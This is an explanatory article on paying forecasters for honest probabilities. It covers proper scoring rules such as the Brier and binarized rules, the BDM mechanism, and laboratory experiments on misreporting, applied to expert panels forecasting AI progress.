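# Paying forecasters for honest probabilities: incentivised belief elicitation and the calibration of forecasts about AI

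## How probabilities are elicited, scored and calibrated

Belief elicitation means getting people to state what they believe as a number, usually a probability. Economists use it in laboratory experiments, statisticians use it to put expert knowledge into their models, and forecasting researchers use it to predict events that have no long record of past cases. Most forecasts about artificial intelligence concern such events. For example, there are no past cases of machines overtaking human researchers to count, so a forecast of it is one person's judgement, and anyone who relies on it has to hope that the person thought carefully and answered honestly. Incentivised elicitation adds a payment that depends on the answer, designed so that an honest and careful answer pays best.

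A subjective probability is a person's own degree of belief that something will happen, expressed as a number from 0 to 100%. A report is the number the person states. Much of the subject concerns how and why the two can differ. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes elicitation as usually involving two people, an expert who has the knowledge and an analyst who draws it out. It treats any computation that later turns the expert's answers into a probability distribution as part of elicitation.

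### From a belief to a scored number

In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help people solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000. LEAP (2025), the write-up of that survey wave, covers answers from 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who are people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

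FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the panel's research, about how he formed one of these beliefs. He first checked the definitions. "Solved" means that the Clay Institute has accepted the solution, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. "Substantially assist" means that five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. He then looked for a base rate and found little to go on, because the Millennium Prize Problems are roughly a century old on average and mathematicians have solved one. But at the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving another.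 Mayland's forecast depended most on how much weight he gave that remark.

Mayland's forecasts were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure is about twice the panel's median. He guessed that other panellists had not seen the Hassabis remark, or had given the prize rules more weight than he did. He also warned that if a question is badly defined, a hundred people may forecast a hundred different questions. So a gap between 20% and 40% can come from different evidence, different readings of the question, or different habits in turning a hunch into a number, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

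FRI combined the individual reports by taking medians. Once the question resolves, meaning that a stated source settles it, FRI can also score each report against the outcome. Events since then show how much depends on that source. In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which it presents as an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. A day later two organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs line by line, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize,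 and its president remarked that the rules date from before AI. General acceptance may also be slow. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, mathematicians disagree about the worth of a proof that a computer has checked but no person has read in full.

If the two-year rule stands, a proof released in November 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will then very probably get an excellent score, even though a computer-checked proof with a very large AI contribution arrived a year before the deadline. It would be a good forecast, but anyone who read it as an estimate of what AI would be able to do in mathematics would have been misled.

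### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability happen. Accuracy is how close each forecast is to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

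Suppose three forecasters answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions, of which twenty turn out "yes". Ana knows only that about a fifth of such questions turn out "yes", so she answers 20% to all of them. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Her average Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). Ben can tell some of the questions apart. He gives 80% to twenty of them, of which sixteen happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four happen. He is also calibrated, and he scores 0.07. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does, but she says 100% where he says 80% and 0% where he says 5%. Four of the twenty events she calls certain don't happen. She is badly calibrated, but her score of 0.08 is still half of Ana's.

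The Brier score splits into two parts that account for this. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the split to Sanders in 1963 and its extension to a family of scores to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. Calibration loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occur. Refinement loss is what remains after correcting the stated probabilities to match those frequencies. Ana's 0.16 and Ben's 0.07 are entirely refinement loss. Carla has the same refinement loss as Ben, plus 0.01 of calibration loss. An analyst who knew her record could replace her 100% with 80% and her 0% with 5%, which would give Ben's forecasts. No such correction exists for Ana, because she gave every question the same probability.

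### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Some payment schemes that look sensible reward dishonest forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average. If she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.70 on average. Under the same scheme, a panellist who privately put the Millennium question at 20% would do best to answer 0%.

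With the Brier score this temptation disappears, and a few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Let p be the forecaster's belief and r the report. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability p, which brings a loss of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which brings a loss of r². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

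The last step only adds and subtracts p². The resulting term p(1 − p) reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the event and does not depend on r. The term (r − p)² is the expected penalty for reporting something other than one's belief. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. When Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, he claimed that a forecaster could not game it.

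Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule that scores only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 20% can report 3% or 45% and expect the same score. The same is true of a flat fee, which gives forecasters no reason to lie but also no reason to put effort into being accurate. Trading profit, another common measure, is not proper at all. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast, argues for the Brier score on the grounds that traders can raise their profit by betting large sums on near-certain events.

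The other standard strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It would give Carla a score of minus infinity the first time she was certain and wrong.

### What a small lie costs

To turn the Brier score into money, an organiser can pay 100 minus 100 times the squared error, in whatever unit suits the budget. Multiplying a proper score by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it proper, so long as the sign is right (a loss becomes a payment). For a forecaster who believes 20%, the possible reports work out like this:

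| Report | Paid if it happens | Paid if it does not | Average at a belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 10% | 19 | 99 | 83 |
| 20% | 36 | 96 | 84 |
| 30% | 51 | 91 | 83 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 48 |

Honest reporting necessarily earns the most, but only by a little. A report ten points away from the forecaster's true belief loses one unit in 84, and a report five points away loses a quarter of a unit. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is severe for large errors and close to nothing for small ones. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten, or shifts a number toward what colleagues will find respectable, loses almost no money.

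Experience will do little to correct the habit either. On any single question, the event has a 20% chance of happening, and if it does, the 30% report scores better than the honest 20%. The honest forecaster does better over many independent questions of this sort, but luck obscures the difference for a long time. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 250 questions.

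Careful research is just as poorly paid. Suppose the forecaster could spend a week reading, after which she would believe either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. Honest reports would then earn 91 or 79 on average, a mean of 85, which is only one unit more than the 84 she would earn without the reading. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), which uses the same quadratic payment as its opening example, makes it a central point that a rule under which truth-telling is optimal may still pay too little to make gathering information worthwhile.

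Raising the stakes helps, but the cost rises in proportion. Redesigning the rule helps less than one might hope, as the table shows. Reports differ in the gap between the payment if the event happens and the payment if it doesn't, which runs from −100 at a report of 0% through −60 at 20% and −40 at 30% to +100 at 100%. If payments must stay between 0 and 100, the gap can change by only 200 in total, and the quadratic rule spreads that change evenly. A rule that punishes errors around 20% more sharply must therefore punish errors elsewhere less sharply. Liu and Saona look for the capped rule that keeps a payee willing to do research at the highest possible cost. For a yes-or-no event, they find that an optimal rule puts the whole change at one point, the belief held before the research. Every report below that point gets one pair of payments, and every report above it gets another. Such a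 rule gives the strongest reason to find out which way the evidence leans, but no reason to distinguish 5% from 15% if both are on the same side of that point. This is a real drawback for a panel meant to produce a usable number.

### What an honest report requires

The algebra proves that honesty is best when certain conditions hold. The outcome must become known, so that the forecast can be scored. The forecaster must have a definite belief to report, care only about the expected payment, and have no other stake in the event or in the answer. The forecaster must also understand the scheme, or at least trust someone who does.

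Scoring a forecast requires a known outcome, which long-range questions don't yet have. A payment that depends on what happens in 2040 gives a forecaster no meaningful incentive today. Neyman's example of such a question is the rise in global temperature over the whole century. Some schemes use other people's answers in place of the outcome. Reciprocal scoring, for example, pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

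The assumption that forecasters care only about their expected payment excludes several ordinary motives, including caution. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes an event is 75% likely and says so gets 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, so a cautious enough analyst will report 50% instead. The binarized scoring rule is meant to remove this motive by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The assumption also fails for forecasters who want to finish first in a contest or to be remembered as the one who predicted an event.

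Outside stakes are common among the people who know most about AI. An employee of an AI company, for example, may own shares that will jump if the company's model solves a Millennium problem. Extra money is worth more to her if the model fails, so she has a reason to report too low a probability of success, which increases her forecasting payment if it does fail. Economists call this hedging. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) discusses the laboratory remedy, which is to give the subject two tasks and pay for only one of them, chosen at random. A forecasting organiser can't do this with an employee's shares, because she keeps them whichever task is chosen. Stakes can also push reported probabilities up, since a company that is raising money gains from confident public predictions. This was part of the reason Mayland doubted the Hassabis remark.

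It is harder than it sounds to ensure that forecasters understand that honest reports earn the most on average. The payment table above does not make this obvious, and a forecaster who has not seen the algebra may well treat it as a set of bets to play strategically. The differences in payment are so small, and the outcomes so noisy, that forecasters will not learn this by trial and error within a study of normal length.

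The last requirement may be the least likely to hold for questions about AI. The derivation assumes that the forecaster already has a probability p. Mayland put real effort into arriving at his 40%, but a panellist with ten minutes and a vague sense that AI is good at mathematics has to make up a number on the spot, and someone else with the same vague sense might write 10% or 50%. A proper rule makes it best for people to report a belief they already hold. Whether it also gets them to form one depends on how much effort that takes, and judging by the sums above, modest payments will rarely make up for it.

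### What "calibrating AI forecasts" can mean

People use the phrase for four activities. The first is offering to pay for honest numbers, which has to be done before the forecaster answers. The second is scoring the numbers once the outcomes are known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, checking forecasts against 38 resolved questions, and finds that the participants had underestimated AI progress. The third is correcting the numbers, as an analyst might do with Carla's, or as several methods that Liu and Saona review do for reports distorted by attitudes to risk. The fourth is weighting the forecasters, so that those who did better on questions with known answers count for more in the combined forecast. Correcting and weighting both need a track record, and for a forecast about 2040 that record has to come from other questions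 that resolve sooner. An analyst who raises today's long-range forecasts because earlier ones were too low assumes that the forecasters have not already learned from that mistake.

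## Burfurd and Wilkening's experiment on who understands the payment scheme

Honest reporting pays best under a proper scoring rule, but forecasters have to know that, or trust someone who does. Experimenters have closely studied how well people understand one scheme, the stochastic Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, which pays in chances of winning a prize. In *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) compared it with introspection, where people state a belief and no payment depends on the answer, to find out whose answers the scheme improves.

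### How the stochastic BDM mechanism works

The name comes from a 1964 method by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak for measuring what a gamble is worth to someone. By the 1970s researchers were using a version of it to measure beliefs, and in 2009 the economist Edi Karni set out the conditions under which this version rewards honest reports.

Suppose a panellist privately thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will win a certain mathematics contest next year, and an organiser wants to learn that probability.

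1. The organiser names a prize, say $100, and the panellist reports a probability r.
2. A computer draws a number x between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely.
3. If x is below r, she holds a bet on the event and wins the $100 if the AI system wins the contest.
4. If x is r or higher, she holds a lottery ticket that wins the $100 with probability x.

If she reports 30% and the computer draws 12%, she bets on the contest. If it draws 64%, she gets a ticket with a 64% chance of winning. Her report sets the point where she switches from the bet to the ticket, and she does best to switch exactly where the ticket becomes better than the bet.

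Let p be her belief. She ends up with the bet with probability r, and the bet wins with probability p, which contributes rp to her chance of the prize. The tickets contribute the sum of x over all draws from r up to 1, which is (1 − r²)/2. Her total chance of winning is therefore

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her report. The second is the Brier penalty from the previous section, halved and charged in chances instead of money, and it disappears only when r equals p. For a belief of 30% the chances are these:

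| Report | Chance of winning through the bet | Chance of winning through a ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| 30% | 9% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

She loses two points by reporting 50% because one draw in five falls between 30% and 50%. On those draws she gets a bet that she thinks has a 30% chance of winning, instead of a ticket that has a 40% chance on average. With a $100 prize, the mistake costs her $2 on average, so the incentive to be precise is as weak as it was under the Brier score.

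### Why caution no longer matters

Under the quadratic payment, Liu and Saona's cautious analyst could report 50% and collect 75 whatever happened. Under the BDM mechanism, the panellist gets either $100 or nothing regardless of her report, which changes only the odds. However much she dislikes risk, she prefers a 54.5% chance of $100 to a 52.5% chance of it. The scheme therefore doesn't need payees to be risk-neutral, that is, to care only about average earnings.

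Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, list the conditions that Karni's scheme still places on the payee. She must have no other stake in the event, so the employee with shares in an AI company remains a problem. The payee must also prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and must value a bet she believes has a 30% chance of winning as much as a lottery with a known 30% chance.

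This last condition is doubtful for questions about AI. Many people prefer a ticket with a known 30% chance of winning to a bet on an event they only guess to be 30% likely, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A panellist with this preference might choose the ticket once its chance of winning reaches 25%, and 25% would then be her best report. An organiser would read that as her belief, although she thinks the event is 30% likely and reported less because she is unsure of her estimate.

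Long horizons also distort reports. If the event resolves in 2030, the bet can't pay before then, but the organiser could pay out a winning lottery ticket tomorrow. An impatient forecaster would then report too low a probability to get the ticket more often. The organiser can prevent this by holding back the lottery prize until 2030 as well, though that makes the payment feel remote.

### When people already know the probability

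All of this assumes that the person being paid has worked out the best reply. Hao and Houser tested whether people do, and made the test as easy as they could by telling subjects the probability.

In 2009 Hao and Houser recruited 130 undergraduates at George Mason University in Virginia. Each student saw a bag A with ten chips, two or three of them white. Bag B also held ten chips and was equally likely to have any number of white chips from one to nine. Drawing a white chip paid $10 and drawing a black one paid $1. Some of the students played what Hao and Houser call the declarative version, which applies the mechanism described above to the two bags. The student typed a number from 1 to 9. If bag B had at least that many white chips, she drew from bag B, and otherwise she drew from bag A. With two white chips in bag A, the best answers are 2 and 3, which give the same odds.

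The instructions never mentioned probability. The experimenter read them aloud, gave a quiz and explained the right answers. Most students got every quiz question right, but only 25 of the 53 students who began with this version (47%) gave one of the two best answers. Picking a number at random would have succeeded 22% of the time. In a survey afterwards, many students showed no sign of noticing that a best answer existed.

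These students had nothing to estimate, so their errors can't have come from poor knowledge of the chips. Hao and Houser use a distinction that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy drew in 1968 between knowing a lot about a matter and being good at expressing that knowledge as a probability. About half of the students failed to express what they knew as the right probability.

The other 77 students began with a clock version. A number on a screen started at 1 and went up by one every five seconds. It would stop at the number of white chips in bag B, which the student didn't know. If she pressed a key before it stopped, she drew from bag B. If it stopped first, she drew from bag A. In theory this is the same scheme, but the student only has to decide, at each number, whether to switch yet. Of the answers the clock recorded, 64% were best answers, compared with 47% in the declarative version.

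Part of that gain arises because the clock leaves some answers unrecorded. When it stops by itself, the experimenter never learns what the student would have answered, which happened to 30 of the 77. With true beliefs as low as 20% and 30%, this happens more often to confused students who wait too long than to those who switch at the right moment. If confused answers are spread evenly, Hao and Houser's formula implies that this filtering alone would raise 47% to about 57%. Hao and Houser also filtered the declared answers artificially, as the clock would have done, and the result still differed from the real clock data, so some students probably did reason better with the clock. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is thin, though. The gap between 64% and 47% is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.096), and in a surprise second round it shrank to 60% against 57%.

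The clock suits a large survey of the public better than a panel of experts. A panellist who believes 80% would have her answer recorded only about one time in five, because the clock would usually stop before reaching 80%. Hao and Houser recommend the declarative version when an organiser can train people thoroughly or wants every individual's answer, and they give experts' opinions as an example.

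### What a quiz is worth

In work published in 2018, the same two Melbourne economists had already tested how much a better explanation helps, using students at their university as subjects. The students had to work out a probability themselves. Bucket A contained two dark balls and one light one, and bucket B contained one dark ball and two light ones. The computer chose a bucket at random and showed the student one ball from it, and the student reported the probability that the ball came from bucket A. The correct answer is 67% if the ball is dark, because two of the three dark balls are in bucket A, and 33% if it is light.

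The first experiment compared three ways of presenting the BDM mechanism to 125 people. One group read a careful description of it. Another read an analogy, adapted from Hao and Houser, in which the lottery is a bag of chips. The third group showed where on a list of lotteries they would switch away from the bet, instead of stating a probability directly. All three groups were about equally accurate. Whole sessions took about 14 minutes with the analogy, 18 with the description and 20 with the list.

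In the second experiment they kept the analogy and removed the quiz from some sessions. Subjects who took the quiz on a computer missed the correct probability by 11.2 percentage points on average, and subjects without a quiz missed it by 20.4. The group without a quiz did worse than if they had ignored the ball and typed 50% every time, which would have given an average error of 17 points. About a quarter of their reports were 0% or 100%. Perhaps some of them typed 100% to mean "I think it's bucket A", not that they were certain.

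The quiz took the average subject about two and a half minutes, making it one of the quickest improvements in this literature. The payments did much less to keep answers accurate. The prize was $15, which is high for a laboratory experiment, and the experimenters paid for one of the fifteen rounds. By the formula above, an 11-point error in the paid round cost a subject about nine cents.

Many of the subjects who took no quiz started by reporting 0% or 100% and gradually moved toward the correct probabilities. After every round, they learned what they had won and how. A panellist making forecasts for 2030 gets no such feedback, so any misunderstanding she starts with will probably last through the whole survey.

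### Sorting the reasoners

The quiz result is an average, so it could mean that everyone is slightly confused or that some people are badly confused. For their 2021 paper, Burfurd and Wilkening therefore first sorted participants by how they reason about chance and then elicited their beliefs.

Burfurd and Wilkening needed a sorting task that would distinguish faulty reasoning from a taste for risk. They chose one in which ways of deciding that depart from Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lead to violations of stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of every prize and a better chance of some. Nobody who understands the odds has a reason to take the dominated option, whatever their attitude to risk.

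A game with two urns, of a kind economists have used since the 2000s, illustrates how this can work. The world is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good world, four of the six balls in the left urn are winners, and so are all six in the right urn. In the bad world, the left urn has two winning balls and the right urn has none. A player draws from the left urn, puts the ball back, and may then draw again from either urn for the same prize. If the first draw wins, the chance of the good world rises to two in three, so the right urn now wins 67% of the time and the left urn 56%. Most people's instinct, though, is to stay with the left urn. If the first draw loses, the left urn wins 44% of the time and the right urn 33%, but the instinct is to switch. People who follow the evidence therefore make the opposite choice, after either result, from people who follow the feeling of winning or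 losing.

Burfurd and Wilkening classified participants as consistent or inconsistent with probabilistic reasoning based on their choices in the first part. They then asked participants for their beliefs about easy and hard problems, using either the BDM mechanism or introspection, and compared the answers with the correct probabilities.

Errors grew more from easy to hard problems under introspection than under the BDM mechanism, while the gap between consistent and inconsistent participants was wider under the mechanism. Burfurd and Wilkening conclude that the payment gets people to think more carefully about their beliefs, but also makes the quality of the data depend more on who is answering.

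The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. Careful thought would narrow the gap between easy and hard problems, but so would a confusing scheme that made people's answers to easy problems worse. The second half fits Hao and Houser's results, since a person who can't find the best reply when she can see the chips won't find it when she also has to work out the odds. It also has some support from an online study. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that high numeracy reduced errors under this mechanism.

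A scheme can therefore help or hurt depending on the mix of people. In a hypothetical example, consistent reasoners miss by 10 points under introspection and inconsistent ones by 14, and the mechanism changes these errors to 8 and 16. In a group split evenly between the two, the average error is 12 points with or without the mechanism, so an experimenter would report that paying for accuracy made no difference. With four consistent reasoners to every inconsistent one, the average error falls from 10.8 to 9.6 points and the scheme appears to work.

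Burfurd and Wilkening ran a follow-up experiment to test whether the consistent participants were simply brighter or tried harder. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, with a Raven task, in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. They measured willingness to make a mental effort with an extended Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would expose. Both scores strongly predicted errors under both the mechanism and introspection. Neither score interacted significantly with the method, so the experiment did not show that bright or diligent people gained more from the payment scheme than others did.

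Such differences need large samples to detect, so the follow-up doesn't prove that intelligence and effort are irrelevant to how well the scheme works. The first result may also have arisen because a test of reasoning about chance resembles the belief problems more closely than a pattern puzzle does, and so better predicts performance on them. Still, general ability predicted who would be accurate but not whom the payment scheme would help, which is relevant to choosing forecasters.

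### From students to panels of AI experts

Organisers pick the members of an AI panel for their knowledge, and there is reason to expect panellists to do better than students. Many machine-learning researchers train models by minimising the logarithmic score, so they would be familiar with the idea of a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Political knowledge was also among the main predictors of accuracy in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 geopolitical events over two years.

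The same data show why selection is not enough. The participants were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, yet they still differed in skill, and the differences were surprisingly stable over time. Cognitive ability and open-mindedness predicted accuracy alongside knowledge. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which presents a one-hour test of forecasting skill, comes closer to Burfurd and Wilkening's distinction. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted forecasters' accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. An AI researcher may be highly intelligent but have only ordinary skill with base rates and Bayesian reasoning.

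Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave participants in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common errors of judgement, and their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of an untrained group. This also suggests that the people who had volunteered to forecast were not already handling probabilities as well as they could.

These studies concern forecasters of world events, and none of them tested the BDM mechanism on AI specialists, for whom the evidence is less direct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A framing effect occurs when people give different answers to essentially the same question because it is worded differently. A person whose probability depends on the wording doesn't have one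 settled p for a payment scheme to reward, however much she knows about AI.

A panel of AI experts probably contains fewer inconsistent reasoners than a student sample, but it may well contain some. Even a small share matters for forecasts of rare events, because confused reports of a very low probability are almost always too high. If every member of a panel believed a catastrophe had a 3% chance, and a fifth of them misread the scheme and typed random numbers between 0 and 100, the average report would be about 12%. The median would stay at 3%, which is a good reason to use medians, though they protect against this error only while the confused members are a minority.

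The review suggests that a panel that answers repeatedly, as FRI's does, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. That should work for random errors, but it won't expose a panellist who misunderstands the payment in the same way every time, since her answers will look steady. A short quiz on the scheme and a round of the urn game before the first question could reveal her misunderstanding.

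## The binarized scoring rule and the comparison with a flat fee

Under a proper scoring rule, people who care only about their average earnings do best by answering honestly. But many people also dislike risk, which pushes their answers toward 50% when a quadratic rule pays them in money. The best-known remedy is the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, as the BDM mechanism does. Many experimenters came to prefer the binarized rule before there was much evidence on whether people answer honestly under it.

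### How risk aversion bends a report

Economists describe caution with a utility function, which gives the value of each sum of money to a particular person. A common example is the square root, under which $100 is worth 10 and $25 is worth 5. Someone with this utility function would prefer a sure $25 to a less than 50% chance of $100.

Suppose this person believes an event is 20% likely and is offered the quadratic payment of $100 minus $100 times the squared error. An honest report pays $36 if the event happens and $96 if it doesn't, which gives her an expected utility of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9.80 = 9.04. A report of 26% pays $45.24 or $93.24, which gives her 0.2 × 6.73 + 0.8 × 9.66 = 9.07. Her best report is about 26%. It lowers her average earnings by 36 cents but pays her about $9 more if the event happens.

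The distortion is proportionally largest for low probabilities. The same person would report between 10% and 11% for an event she thinks is 5% likely, and nearly 4% for one she thinks is 1% likely. A panel's 4% estimate of a catastrophe could therefore come from people who believe 1% and dislike gambles. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats the payment as all the money she has. If she adds the same payment to $50,000 in savings, her best report barely moves from 20%. Caution about money therefore seems an incomplete explanation for reports that lean toward 50%, though for years it was the usual one.

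An analyst can try to undo the distortion afterwards. In 2009, Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed asking each person to report some known probabilities, measuring how far the reports are from the true values, and correcting the person's other answers accordingly. This adds questions to the survey, and it works only if people distort their reports of uncertain beliefs in the same way as their reports of known probabilities.

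### Paying in chances of one prize

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published the binarized scoring rule in 2013. It replaces the quadratic payment with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A forecaster who reports a probability of r has a 1 − (1 − r)² chance of the prize if the event happens and a 1 − r² chance if it doesn't. A report of 20% therefore gives a 36% chance if the event happens and a 96% chance if it doesn't, where the quadratic rule pays $36 or $96.

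If p is her belief, her overall chance of winning is

W = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

As under the BDM mechanism, her report changes only her chance of winning the prize, so the shape of her utility function doesn't affect which report is best. She does best to maximize W, which is highest when r equals p. An error reduces her chance of winning by (r − p)², twice the reduction under the BDM mechanism with the same prize. This is still small, since a ten-point error lowers her chance by one percentage point.

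An organiser can run the rule without showing anyone a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when her report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, she wins when her report is below the larger one. For example, if she reports 20% and the event happens, she loses only when both numbers exceed 20. This occurs in 64% of draws, so she has a 36% chance of winning, which matches the formula.

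The rule still assumes that the forecaster combines the odds of the event with the odds of each ticket, and cares only about her resulting chance of winning. It also assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, question this second assumption, because psychologists have argued that people prefer bets on their own ability to equivalent random bets. An AI researcher forecasting whether her own team will pass a benchmark may enjoy the prize more if her team succeeds, which gives her a reason to report too high a probability. Paying in chances of a prize also doesn't correct for distortions caused by owning shares in an AI company, or by prizes that arrive years later.

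In the first tests, the binarized rule did better than the quadratic one. Hossain and Okui had the same people answer under both rules, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same results when each person answered under only one. But comparing two paid rules can't show how many people tell the truth under the better one.

### What people did when they saw the odds

To find that out, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked people for a probability they already knew, as Hao and Houser had. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, for example 2 in 10, that the computer would select the red one. They then reported how likely red was, with an $8 prize at stake. The best answer was to report the chance they had been told, and Danz and colleagues counted anything else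 as a false report. Each student did this for ten rounds, and in every round also made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

Five groups of about 60 students were told, in the same words, that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| Group | What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the known chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
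|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A description in words, the odds for each possible answer as they moved the slider, and the odds they had earned after each round | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Calculator | All of that, plus a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description | The description in words only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No information | Only that an $8 prize was at stake | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
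| Feedback, first two rounds | The odds they had earned, after each round | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | As above | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% |

The students who saw the odds for every possible answer, with no tool to combine them, gave the worst answers. In the Information group, 85% of the students at least once misreported a number they had just read, compared with 50% in the group without information. The Feedback group started out as honest as the group without information but became less honest as they learned from their payments how the rule worked. This is a problem for a panel that pays its members repeatedly, because they learn about the odds from each payment statement.

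The false reports also tended to lean toward 50%. When the known chance was something other than 50%, 54% of the Information group's false reports fell between that chance and 50%, and 33% went toward the nearer end of the scale. That difference alone just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.058), but the comparison between groups is stronger. Reports that leaned toward 50% made up 28.3% of the answers when students could see the odds and 5.8% when they couldn't. The share that leaned toward the nearer end did not differ significantly (17.2% against 10.8%).

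The chances of winning show why people were tempted to move their reports toward the middle. Suppose the chance of red is 20%, and a student raises her report from 20% to 30%. Her chance of winning rises from 36% to 51% if the urn is red and falls from 96% to 91% if it is blue. A gain of fifteen percentage points looks better than a loss of five, but blue is four times as likely, so after weighting by the chance of each colour she gains three points and loses four. The change looks even more attractive near the ends of the scale. If the chance of red is 1%, raising her report from 1% to 11% increases her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is red and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is blue. Her overall chance of winning still falls by one point.

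Some students said in the questionnaire that they stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn came up. One thought this was the best chance available, although an honest report of 20% wins 84% of the time. Others may have understood the trade-off and still preferred to avoid poor odds with either urn. Danz and colleagues roughly divide the false reports made when the true probability was not 50% into three groups. About 38% would have occurred without any information on the odds, for example from confusion about the task. About 25% disappeared with the calculator, so they probably came from failing to combine the odds. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives.

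Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports. At the end of the session the students chose between gambles and sure sums, and those who avoided the gambles were no more likely to misreport or to lean toward 50%. Danz and colleagues also ran the quadratic money payment online, with and without information about the odds. False reports were again more common with the information (39.2% against 25.6%), and again risk attitudes did not predict them. They allow that risk aversion could still play a part under the quadratic rule, but they found no sign of it. The binarized rule seems to have removed a distortion that was not the main cause of false reports.

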